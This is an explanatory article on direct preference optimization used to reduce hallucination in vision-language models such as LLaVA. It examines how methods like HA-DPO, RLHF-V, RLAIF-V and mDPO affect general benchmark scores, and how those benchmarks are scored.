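# Does training vision-language models to hallucinate less lower their general benchmark scores?

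## Preference training against hallucination and the tests used to check its side effects

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes a reply. Sometimes the reply describes things that the image does not show, a fault known as hallucination. To reduce it, developers often add a last round of preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same image and question, one accurate and one partly invented, and makes the accurate answer more probable relative to the other. This changes weights that the model's other abilities also depend on, so developers run general tests of visual ability before and after the training. Published results differ. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that general performance rose as hallucination fell, while *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard form of this training often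 left general abilities noticeably worse.

### How the models work and what hallucination looks like

Models from the LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) family recur throughout this research. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, which has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projection, here a single trainable matrix, converts those vectors to the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

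The first of two training stages adjusted only the projection, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second adjusted the projection and the language model together, using 158,000 question-and-answer samples, while the encoder stayed fixed. A text-only GPT-4 wrote those samples from captions and object coordinates. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives 558,000 image-text pairs and 665,000 instruction samples for the successor, LLaVA-1.5. After both stages, the model follows instructions but has had no preference training, and it serves as the base model against which later gains and losses are measured.

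One of Liu and colleagues' test images shows an open refrigerator with a box of strawberries and several yogurts. When they asked whether the refrigerator contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt, LLaVA answered yes, although nothing in the image shows that any of the yogurt is strawberry-flavoured. Hallucination here means any content in an answer that the image does not support, such as an absent object, a wrong colour or count, or an unsupported relation between two things that are present.

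### Direct preference optimization

Most of the training covered here uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a simplification of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a separate reward model to predict those comparisons, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty, equal to a coefficient beta times the KL divergence, keeps the language model close to its starting point. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

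Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can do without the separate reward model. For any given reward, the penalised objective has a known optimum: take the starting model's probability for an answer, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by beta, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this expression gives beta times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The usual statistical model of pairwise choice, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference the prompt term cancels. Only the probabilities that two language models assign to two answers remain. With an image among the inputs, the loss that training minimises is

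$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid m,q) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)$$

The terms are as follows.

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs. Each entry has an image $m$, a question $q$, a chosen (better) answer $y_w$ and a rejected (worse) answer $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over entries.
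- $\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the base model.
- $\Delta(y)$ is the log ratio of answer $y$, the logarithm of its probability in the first model divided by its probability in the second. It is positive if the answer has become more probable since training began.
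- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is the coefficient carried over from the KL penalty.

The margin is the difference between the two log ratios, $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$. It measures how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has risen than the rejected answer's since training began.

The refrigerator photo can illustrate how this loss applies to a pair of captions. In the procedure of Zhao and colleagues, the vision-language model first writes its own description of an image. GPT-4 compares the description with detailed human annotations, corrects any errors, and then rewrites both versions in a single style. Without that last step, the chosen caption would read like GPT-4 and the rejected one like the original model, and the model could learn the difference in style. For the refrigerator photo, the rejected caption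 might be "The shelf holds strawberries, milk and a strawberry yogurt", and the chosen caption might differ only in ending with "a blueberry yogurt".

Before the first update the two models are identical, so both log ratios and the margin are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The update raises the log-probability of the chosen caption and lowers that of the rejected one. A caption's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. These two captions are the same up to the flavour, so the shared part cancels and the loss acts on "blueberry" and "strawberry". Most real pairs differ in more places, and the loss acts on all those differences too.

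If, after some updates, the chosen caption has gained 1 unit of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 4, the margin is 5, and with beta at 0.1 the loss has fallen to 0.47. Each pair's weight in the update shrinks as its margin grows, so pairs the model still ranks wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would also be 0.47 if the chosen caption had lost 2 units and the rejected one 7. Such a fall in the chosen caption's probability is called likelihood displacement, and Wang and colleagues often observed it in multimodal training.

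Beta determines how large a margin is needed to satisfy the loss. To bring $\sigma$ up to 0.9, the margin must reach about 22 at a beta of 0.1, which Wang and colleagues used, but only about 11 at 0.2, which Qiu and colleagues used. A larger beta therefore lets the model stay closer to the reference model. Qiu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a high beta preserves generalisation, while a low one gives the preference data more influence but risks overfitting.

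The loss measures each answer's probability relative to the reference model, so a caption gets no credit for having been probable before training. The reference model is also all that remains of the KL penalty, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as entering the loss only implicitly. The loss has no separate term for drift and compares the two models only on the answers in the training set. It does not measure how the model now does arithmetic or reads street signs, which is one reason why training can change abilities that the preference pairs do not cover.

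### The alignment tax

A loss of other abilities from training a model to behave as people want is called an "alignment tax", a term that comes from work on text-only models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on demonstrations and comparisons from about 40 contractors. The contractors clearly preferred the resulting InstructGPT models, but these did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests: the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion set HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an example of an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it, without lowering the contractors' ratings, by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Zhao and colleagues borrowed the idea, adding a second term to the DPO loss to continue training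 the model on its earlier instruction data.

For vision-language models, the alignment tax is the drop in a general benchmark score from the base model to the preference-trained model, measured under the same test setup. The base model here has already been instruction-tuned, so the tax covers only the preference stage. Ouyang and colleagues instead measured from GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. Requiring the same setup excludes comparisons in which the prompt, the scoring script or the grading model changed between the two measurements. If the score rises, there is no tax on that benchmark.

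### Tests of hallucination

Hallucination benchmarks measure whether the training reduced hallucination. Some use yes-or-no questions and others use open-ended ones, and a model can improve on one kind without improving on the other.

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. Qiu and colleagues report its F1 score averaged over three kinds of question. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it confirms.

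Object HalBench measures how often a model mentions objects that are not in the images it describes. The two forms of its metric, CHAIR, are the share of responses with at least one invented object and the share of all mentioned objects that are invented. Wang and colleagues used 300 test instances and eight prompts.

AMBER has a written part and a yes-or-no part, with about 15,000 items in total according to *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). The written part uses 1,000 images and yields four measures: a variant of CHAIR; the rate of responses with hallucinations; how closely the hallucinations resemble human ones; and coverage, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. Coverage matters because a model that names fewer objects will usually invent fewer, and so appear to improve on the other three measures.

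MMHal-Bench has open-ended questions of eight types on 12 object topics. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 and judges whether it contains a hallucination.

Zhao and colleagues added their own measure, the sentence-level hallucination ratio. The model describes 200 images, GPT-4 checks every sentence against the human annotations, and the ratio is the share of all sentences that contain a hallucination. They estimate that GPT-4's checks are about 95 percent accurate.

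### Tests of general ability

General benchmarks cover a wider range of skills than hallucination benchmarks, and their scoring rules differ so much that a ten-point change can be trivial on one and very large on another. Most date from 2023 or 2024 and are still used. For example, *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses MME and MMStar alongside the hallucination benchmarks POPE and MMHal-Bench.

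*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs each image with two questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, each followed by the instruction "Please answer yes or no". Each of the 14 subtasks is worth up to 200 points, 100 for accuracy over single questions and 100 for "accuracy+", the share of images for which both answers are right. The ten perception subtasks, worth up to 2,000 points in total, involve recognising posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks, reading text, and judging the existence, count, position and colour of objects. The four cognition subtasks, worth up to 800 points in total, test commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and code.

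The pairing penalises a model that always gives the same answer. PandaGPT, an early model, scored 50 out of 200 on counting, with 50 percent accuracy and zero accuracy+, the same result as always answering "yes". Random guessing would average 75 points per subtask, for totals of 750 on perception and 300 on cognition. Qiu and colleagues list the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 at 307.5 on cognition before any preference training, which is so close to chance that it leaves little room for a measurable loss.

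The subtasks also differ greatly in size but carry equal weight. Fu and colleagues count 1,187 images and 2,374 questions in all, with 200 images each for scenes, landmarks and artworks but only 20 each for text reading, arithmetic, translation and code. If a model already answers one of an image's two questions correctly, answering the other correctly adds 0.75 points in the landmark subtask and 7.5 points in the arithmetic subtask. The existence subtask tests nearly the same skill as POPE, so part of a gain in MME perception may be the intended reduction in hallucination being counted a second time.

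*MMBench* (2023) introduced over 3,000 multiple-choice questions covering 20 abilities, from recognizing attributes to logical reasoning. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) gives the number as 3,217. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, CircularEval, the model receives each question several times with the options rotated, and the answer counts only if it is right every time. A model that always picked option A would get about a quarter of four-option questions right in a single pass but none under CircularEval. The rule typically lowers scores by 10 to 20 percent, according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), so single-pass and circular results should not be compared with each other. When a reply does not state its option clearly, a language model extracts the choice from the text. Final scores can come from an official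 server, to which *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) submitted its predictions.

**SEED-Bench and MMStar** are both multiple-choice tests that report plain accuracy. *SEED-Bench* (2023) covers 12 dimensions of spatial and temporal understanding with about 19,000 questions; *SEED-Bench-2* (2023) gives the exact count as 19,242. Human annotators supplied the correct options, and scoring needs no grading model. Papers on image models often leave out the questions about video. Qiu and colleagues used about 14,000 questions.

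MMStar, from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), addresses the problem that language models can answer many questions in older tests without the image. A text-only model can solve more than half of ScienceQA, for example. MMStar keeps 1,500 questions that require the image. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) traces 424 of them to SEED-Bench, 366 to MMBench, and the rest to four other sets. Because more than half of MMStar comes from two benchmarks that are often reported in the same results table, agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it seems.

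**GQA.** GQA questions cover objects, their attributes and their relations in real photographs, and many need several steps of reasoning. The model answers in free text, and the scorer checks whether the answer matches a short reference, usually a word or brief phrase. If the reference is "blue", the reply "The car next to the tree is blue" is correct but may not match. Such an answer-format failure lowers the score even though the model interpreted the image correctly, and training on long captions may well encourage long replies. Format can also affect multiple-choice scoring. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, *PEAR* (2026) reports that the standard scorer could not extract a valid answer from a small set of replies because of their format, so a GPT-4o judge scored them instead.

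The version of **LLaVA-Bench** in general use, In-the-Wild, has 24 images and 60 open questions. The images include memes, paintings and sketches, and Liu and colleagues paired each one with a detailed description written by hand. A text-only GPT-4 first answers each question from the description to provide a reference answer. A GPT-4 judge then receives the question, the description, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and rates each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The final score is the model's average rating as a percentage of the reference answers' average, so a model that averages 6 against a reference average of 8 scores 75.

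The judge in this setup never sees the image, and different papers use different judges. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023) used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and warned that with so few questions its comparisons might not be statistically significant. *Beyond Logits* (2026) uses GPT-5 and prompts it to assess only accuracy and detail. Scores from the two papers are not on a common scale.

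LLaVA-Bench results can also disagree sharply with those of the other tests. *Vision-Flan* (2024) reports that the original LLaVA scores 70.8 on LLaVA-Bench, about level with LLaVA-1.5, but only 38.7 on MMBench, where LLaVA-1.5 scores 66.7. The paper hypothesizes that LLaVA-Bench depends less on a strong grasp of the image than on the language model's prior knowledge, and that training on text written by GPT-4 teaches models to give the long answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers.

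## What HA-DPO, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and mDPO report about their own models

HA-DPO and RLHF-V, from 2023, and RLAIF-V and mDPO, from 2024, are early methods of preference training against hallucination, and researchers often compare newer methods with them. To measure general ability, the HA-DPO team ran MME, the RLHF-V team ran LLaVA-Bench and a question-answering test called VQAv2, and the RLAIF-V team ran MMStar. The mDPO team ran no general benchmark. The base models date from the same years and have 3 to 13 billion parameters, so all the scores below are for small models that are well behind the models of 2026.

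### HA-DPO

In HA-DPO (hallucination-aware direct preference optimization), Zhao and colleagues use GPT-4 to correct a model's own image descriptions and rewrite the original and corrected versions in the same style. They started with 2,000 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with dense human annotations. GPT-4 wrote three versions of each accurate and each hallucinated description. It also turned descriptions into questions with a right and a wrong answer, bringing the total to about 16,000 pairs. They trained three models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small added matrices. No run took more than about two hours on eight GPUs.

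The three runs used different training settings as well as different base models. Beta was 0.1 in all three, but the learning rate for MiniGPT-4 was 50 times the rate for LLaVA-1.5. The extra loss term that continues the earlier instruction training had a weight of 0.5 for MiniGPT-4 and zero for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, so those two models were trained with plain DPO.

The MME results follow, with two reference rows worked out from the benchmark's scoring rule.

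| Model | Perception before | Perception after | Cognition before | Cognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 733.79 | 1,092.18 | 198.21 | 234.28 |
| InstructBLIP (13B) | 1,344.91 | 1,416.23 | 232.50 | 233.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 1,510.74 | 1,502.58 | 355.71 | 313.93 |
| Random guessing | 750 | – | 300 | – |
| Always answering "yes" | 500 | – | 200 | – |

MiniGPT-4's total rises from 932 to 1,326, or 42 percent, and Zhao and colleagues put this figure in their abstract. They conclude that general capabilities showed "a clear improvement" once the hallucinations were gone. In support they cite the gains of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, and they do not mention LLaVA-1.5, which lost 8 points on perception and 42 on cognition. (The MiniGPT-4 figures in their discussion, 726.72 rising to 1,051.41 on perception, also differ from those in their table. They may come from an earlier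 run.)

It is unclear how much of MiniGPT-4's gain reflects better vision, because before training the model said "yes" to about 98 percent of POPE's questions, according to Zhao and colleagues. The right answer to half of those questions is "no". On MME, always saying "yes" earns 50 points per subtask, which is what PandaGPT scored on counting. That adds up to 500 of 2,000 points over the ten perception subtasks and 200 of 800 over the four cognition subtasks. MiniGPT-4's cognition score was 198, almost the same as a model would get by always saying "yes".

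MiniGPT-4's perception score of 734 is well above 500, so it must sometimes have correctly said no on those subtasks. A simplified calculation shows roughly how often. If a model says yes whenever yes is correct, and also correctly says no on a share $s$ of the images, its subtask total is $50 + 150s$, because each of those images raises both accuracy and accuracy+. MiniGPT-4's average of 73 points per perception subtask would then mean that it correctly said no on about 16 percent of images, and its average of 109 after training would mean about 39 percent.

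The gain reflects some real ability, since a model can say no to the right questions only if it can tell them apart. But the model may have had that ability before training and rarely used it because it tended to agree. Its image descriptions support this explanation. After training, MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's easiest set of yes-or-no questions rose from 51 to 86 percent, while the share of hallucinated sentences in its descriptions fell only from 47.3 to 44.4 percent. If the training had taught the model to see much better, its descriptions would probably have improved more.

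The other two models fit this explanation. Averaged over the three POPE question sets, InstructBLIP said yes 62 percent of the time before training and LLaVA-1.5 55 percent. The models that said yes more often also gained more on MME perception, a test that penalizes this habit. MiniGPT-4 gained 358 points and InstructBLIP 71, while LLaVA-1.5 lost 8. Three models with different training settings cannot prove the explanation. MiniGPT-4 was also the only one to receive further instruction training, which could have raised its score by itself.

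On cognition, only the LLaVA-1.5 result gives much evidence about a possible alignment tax. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP scored below random guessing both before and after training, so they had no measurable ability to lose. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 56 points above random guessing to 14 above. This drop calls for some caution, because Qiu and colleagues list the same untrained model at 307.5, which is 48 points below Zhao and colleagues' starting score, and that difference is larger than the drop itself. But Zhao and colleagues presumably ran both of their own measurements in the same way, and on those, the best of their three base models scored slightly worse after training.

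### RLHF-V

For *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues had human annotators read a vision-language model's answers to about 1,400 prompts and rewrite only the segments that the image did not support. The corrected answer became the chosen one and the original the rejected one. Answers averaged 64 words with 2.65 corrected segments, and 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 percent positions and 17 percent numbers. Yu and colleagues preferred this to asking annotators to rank two long answers, because each answer often has its own faults, which a ranking does not identify.

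They also changed the loss so that the corrected words count for more. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. Their variant, dense direct preference optimization, scores an answer as

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

where $x$ is the image and prompt, $y_u$ the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, and $\gamma$ a weight that Yu and colleagues set to 5. If 8 tokens of a 64-token answer lie in corrected segments, they would carry an eighth of the weight in an equal count. Here they carry 40 parts out of 96, or 42 percent. Dividing by $N$ turns the sum into an average, which makes the margins much smaller. The beta of 0.5 in this recipe is therefore not comparable with a beta of 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

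Yu and colleagues started from Muffin, which has a 13-billion-parameter language model. They trained all of Muffin's weights, making seven passes over the preference data in under an hour on eight GPUs. They also made two changes unrelated to preferences. They fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a large set of images with questions and short human answers, and they stopped cropping training images at random, since a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions.

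Yu and colleagues tested general ability on a version of LLaVA-Bench with 90 questions, 30 for each of three skills, instead of the 60-question In-the-Wild version. The finished model scored higher than Muffin, its base model, on conversation (93.1 against 89.3), but lower on detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 against 97.7). The simple average of the three fell from 88.9 to 86.7. Yu and colleagues describe the helpfulness results as "strong and comparable to the base model" and conclude that the method makes a model more trustworthy without making it less helpful. That conclusion is generous, since two of the three scores fell. It has some further support from GPT-4's rating of how informative the answers on MMHal-Bench are, which rose from 33.4 to 40.0.

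Lower scores on these two skills do not necessarily mean worse visual or reasoning ability. In the same table, LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, scores 111.4 on complex reasoning, meaning that the GPT-4 judge rated its answers above the reference answers. But human annotators found hallucinations in 72.6 percent of its responses to a mixed set of 146 questions, compared with 55.5 percent for RLHF-V. Yu and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF's answers as far more engaging but padded with long and less relevant additions. If the judge rewards such additions, a model that has learned to leave out what it cannot see will lose points. The lower score on detailed description could have the same cause, although the paper has no figures on how the length of Muffin's answers changed.

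The comparison with Muffin does not show which change lowered the scores, because it combines the effects of VQAv2 fine-tuning, the end of image cropping and the preference stage. Only the effect of the preference stage belongs to the alignment tax. VQAv2 answers are so short that training on them could well discourage detailed replies. Separating the effects would require LLaVA-Bench scores for Muffin after VQAv2 fine-tuning alone, which Yu and colleagues do not report.

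They do give that comparison for VQAv2 accuracy and for hallucination. The table below gives the relevant rows. The middle column of figures is the share of all responses on the 146 questions that people judged to contain a hallucination. The last column is accuracy on the 107,000 questions of a VQAv2 test set.

| Model | Responses with hallucinated objects (%) | Responses with any hallucination (%) | VQAv2 accuracy (%) |
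|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 74.7 | not reported |
| VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 34.3 | 65.1 | 80.0 |
| Full recipe with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 57.5 | 80.0 |
| Full recipe | 21.9 | 55.5 | 80.0 |
| Full recipe with random cropping | 18.5 | 59.6 | 77.1 |

The preference stage did not measurably lower VQAv2 accuracy, which is 80.0 with and without it, on a test large enough to show a half-point fall. Random cropping, by comparison, lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. VQAv2 is a favourable test, though, because the model had just been trained on the same kind of question with data from the same source. Yu and colleagues include VQAv2 among the results that match the base model, Muffin, but their table has no VQAv2 score for Muffin, so it does not support that part of the claim.

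Overall hallucination fell from 74.7 to 55.5 percent. Half of that drop came with the extra fine-tuning on VQAv2 and half with the preference stage. The drop in hallucinated objects came entirely from the preference stage.

Yu and colleagues also applied the recipe to a stronger base model and released the result as OmniLMM-12B. They report that it scored 1,637 on MME perception and 71.1 on the image part of SEED-Bench, which are good scores for its size. They give no scores from before the preference training, so the results don't show whether that training helped or hurt.

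### RLAIF-V

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, later replaced the human annotators with a second open model. The model in training wrote several answers to the same image and question, using the same settings but different random seeds. Pairs of these answers are on-policy data, meaning that the model being trained wrote both, while pairs from another model, a person or an editing procedure are off-policy. On-policy answers share a style, so the difference between them is more likely to be in their accuracy.

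To compare answers, the method uses a language model to split each one into single claims and turn each claim into a yes-or-no question. For the refrigerator photo, "the shelf holds milk" becomes "Does the shelf hold milk?" A labelling model then uses the image to assign probabilities to "yes" and "no". The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable. Two answers with different scores can form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer, and each question supplies at most two pairs. After a round of ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.1, the updated model generates new answers and the process repeats. Training ran for four rounds, each with 4,000 prompts drawn from image description, landmark and film collections, and from question-answering sets that include VQAv2 and TextVQA, a test of reading text in images.

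Yu and colleagues trained two models in this way. The much larger LLaVA-NeXT, with 34 billion parameters, labelled the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A version of OmniLMM-12B without earlier preference training labelled its own answers. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with invented objects fell by 81 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77 percent for OmniLMM-12B, relative to the base models.

MMStar scores rose from 33.3 to 35.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 39.7 to 40.9 for OmniLMM-12B, or about 32 and 18 more correct answers on a test of 1,500 questions. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method improves trustworthiness without sacrificing performance on other tasks, and their table supports this. The OmniLMM result is more interesting because no stronger model supplied the judgements, whereas some of LLaVA-1.5's gain could be knowledge acquired from a labeller almost five times its size.

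However, the paper's later version bases its broad claim that "other tasks" did not suffer on a single multiple-choice test, MMStar, and its appendix adds no other standard benchmark. The first version names LLaVA-Bench In-the-Wild as a second measure of helpfulness.

The scoring rule could favour short answers, and MMStar would not detect that. An answer with two correct claims and no errors scores zero, while one with nine correct claims and one error scores minus one, so the less informative answer scores higher. Yu and colleagues found a bias toward short answers when they used the trained 12-billion-parameter model to choose the best of 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5. Without a correction for length, the chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary answers, and they warn that this could lose a good deal of information. They corrected for length when choosing among finished answers,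 but that does not change what the model learned from the pairs during training.

Yu and colleagues built their own test, RefoMB, which could detect a loss of useful content. It has 120 images with three open-ended instructions each, covering eight skills from recognising details to creative writing. GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, using a human-checked description of the image that averages about 700 words. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the two models are level. On the 261 instructions in the test portion, the overall win rate rose from 15.5 to 18.2 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 16.5 to 25.9 percent for OmniLMM.

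These figures partly support the claim of no general loss. The overall verdict combines helpfulness with the number of hallucinations, and the separate win rate for trustworthiness rose by 8 to 9 points for both models. A model could therefore win more often overall by hallucinating less, even if its answers became slightly less helpful.

The results for single skills are too unstable to show whether the training harmed any of them. On the 11 text-reading instructions in the development portion, LLaVA-1.5's overall win rate rose from 4.6 to 18.2 percent, while OmniLMM's fell from 19.7 to 4.6 percent. On the 28 in the test portion, LLaVA-1.5's win rate fell by about 2 points and OmniLMM's rose by about 2.

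### mDPO

Wang and colleagues designed mDPO after an experiment with Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench. It seemed that the model could reduce the DPO loss by learning which kind of text was better, without using the images.

The method keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds two terms. If $\Delta(y\mid m)$ stands for the log ratio of answer $y$ when the model sees image $m$, they are

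$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w\mid m_w) - \Delta(y_w\mid m_l)]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w\mid m_w) - \delta\big)$$

The first term compares the original image $m_w$ with $m_l$, a damaged version made by randomly cropping less than 20 percent of it, while the question and the chosen answer $y_w$ stay the same. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability with the original image than with the damaged one, which the model can achieve only by using the image. For the refrigerator caption, "a blueberry yogurt" should become more probable when the yogurt is in view than when the crop has removed it.

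The anchor term is meant to counter likelihood displacement. In the earlier worked example, ordinary DPO gave the same loss whether the chosen caption had gained 1 unit of log-probability or lost 2. With $\delta = 0$, as in standard mDPO, and $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor term is 0.64 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. The higher loss discourages a fall in log-probability but doesn't rule it out. In the paper's ablation, the image term accounted for more of the improvement than the anchor did.

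The 10,000 pairs come from Silkie, a set of comparisons in which GPT-4V rated answers from 12 models, so most of the text is off-policy for the model being trained. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B for three epochs with LoRA, and trained an ordinary DPO baseline with the same data and settings.

Wang and colleagues tested their mDPO models on three hallucination benchmarks: MMHal-Bench, Object HalBench and the generative part of AMBER. The paper reports no scores on MME, MMBench, SEED-Bench, GQA, MMStar or LLaVA-Bench. It claims that mDPO significantly improves model performance, "particularly in reducing hallucination", which is a narrower claim than the other three papers make. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that three benchmarks cover a limited range of tasks. Their results neither show nor rule out an alignment tax, so any estimate of one has to come from later tests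 by other researchers.

AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, also measures coverage, the share of annotated objects that a model's descriptions mention. Bunny's coverage was 75.6 percent originally, 74.1 percent after ordinary DPO and 67.4 percent after mDPO. With mDPO, the model lost about one in nine of the objects it used to report correctly. Wang and colleagues call this decrease minor beside the improvement in hallucination, where the share of responses with an error fell from 64.9 to 37.7 percent, and many users would accept that exchange. LLaVA-1.5's coverage rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.4 percent.

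The MMHal-Bench scores for Bunny are also uneven. The average rating rose from 2.11 to 2.96 out of 6, but about half of that gain came from one of the eight question types, adversarial questions that assume something false about the image. The rating on those rose from 0.83 to 4.17. The rating on questions about attributes such as colour fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with ordinary DPO and to 3.08 with mDPO. Each type has only 12 questions, so the fall may be due to chance. MME and MMBench test attribute recognition, a basic visual skill, on many more images, so running either benchmark would have been a simple way to check.

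### What authors' own tables can establish

Developers usually want to show that their method works, so the losses they report deserve some weight. These include lower MME scores for LLaVA-1.5 after HA-DPO and lower LLaVA-Bench scores for RLHF-V. The favourable results are also informative, within limits. RLAIF-V reports a large reduction in hallucination with a stable or slightly higher MMStar score, which shows that such training does not have to lower general scores.

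Readers cannot use these tables to rank the methods by their side effects. HA-DPO, RLAIF-V and mDPO all report results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but HA-DPO gives an MME score, RLAIF-V gives an MMStar score and mDPO gives no general score. The papers don't show whether the HA-DPO model would also have gained on MMStar, or whether the RLAIF-V model would have lost points on MME cognition. They also differ in training sets, learning rates and numbers of training passes, so even scores on the same benchmark would not show what caused a difference.

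The developers also choose which tests to run and which results to publish, sometimes for good reasons. Yu and colleagues avoided yes-or-no tests for RLHF-V because they considered them a poor guide to how a model behaves when it writes long answers. As a result, each method has been through at most one or two general tests, and a missing benchmark may mean a bad result, a good result left out for space, or a test that nobody ran. The tables also give single scores without error ranges, so readers cannot tell whether a change of 2 points on MMStar or 8 on MME perception is larger than the difference between two training runs with the same settings.

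## Comparisons of several methods on the same base model

To compare methods fairly, one team has to score the base model and its preference-trained versions with the same prompts and scripts, because scores for the same base model vary between papers. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 33.3 on MMStar in two of the papers discussed below and 32.4 in a third, and several of the methods they test change the score by less than this 0.9-point difference. The same-base comparisons range from no measurable loss to a 17-point drop on GQA. The largest losses on GQA and SEED-Bench come from training on the same preference dataset.

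### Plain DPO on three LLaVA models

Qiu and colleagues report those losses. Their method, DA-DPO, gives easy preference pairs less weight, and their baseline was plain DPO. The 180,000 preference pairs came from an earlier project, BPO (bootstrapped preference optimization). BPO makes its rejected answers either by having a model answer with a weakened view of the image or by having a language model insert errors into a good answer. Qiu and colleagues trained for one pass over the data.

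The base models were LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer and stronger model from the same family. Each cell below gives the score before and after plain DPO, then the change in points and in percent.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 → 45.3 (−16.7, −26.9%) | 63.0 → 60.9 (−2.1, −3.3%) | 59.6 → 55.0 (−4.6, −7.7%) |
| SEED-Bench | 66.1 → 57.8 (−8.3, −12.6%) | 67.5 → 53.5 (−14.0, −20.7%) | 75.8 → 73.7 (−2.1, −2.8%) |
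| MME perception | 1,510.7 → 1,409.4 (−101.3, −6.7%) | 1,496.7 → 1,450.6 (−46.1, −3.1%) | 1,580.4 → 1,545.4 (−35.0, −2.2%) |
| MME cognition | 307.5 → 315.0 (+7.5, +2.4%) | 308.9 → 276.4 (−32.5, −10.5%) | 406.4 → 364.6 (−41.8, −10.3%) |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 → 70.5 (+6.7, +10.5%) | 71.2 → 74.1 (+2.9, +4.1%) | 80.0 → 72.9 (−7.1, −8.9%) |

Twelve of the fifteen scores fell, some by far too much to be chance. On SEED-Bench, which has about 14,000 questions, the 13B model gave almost 2,000 fewer correct answers. The percentages understate that loss, because guessing among four options would score about 25 points. The 13B model lost a third of the points it had scored above that level. Answer-format failures may account for part of the 7B model's fall on GQA.

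MME cognition scores are not very informative for the two LLaVA-1.5 models because both started close to chance. OneVision started 106 points above chance and lost 42 points.

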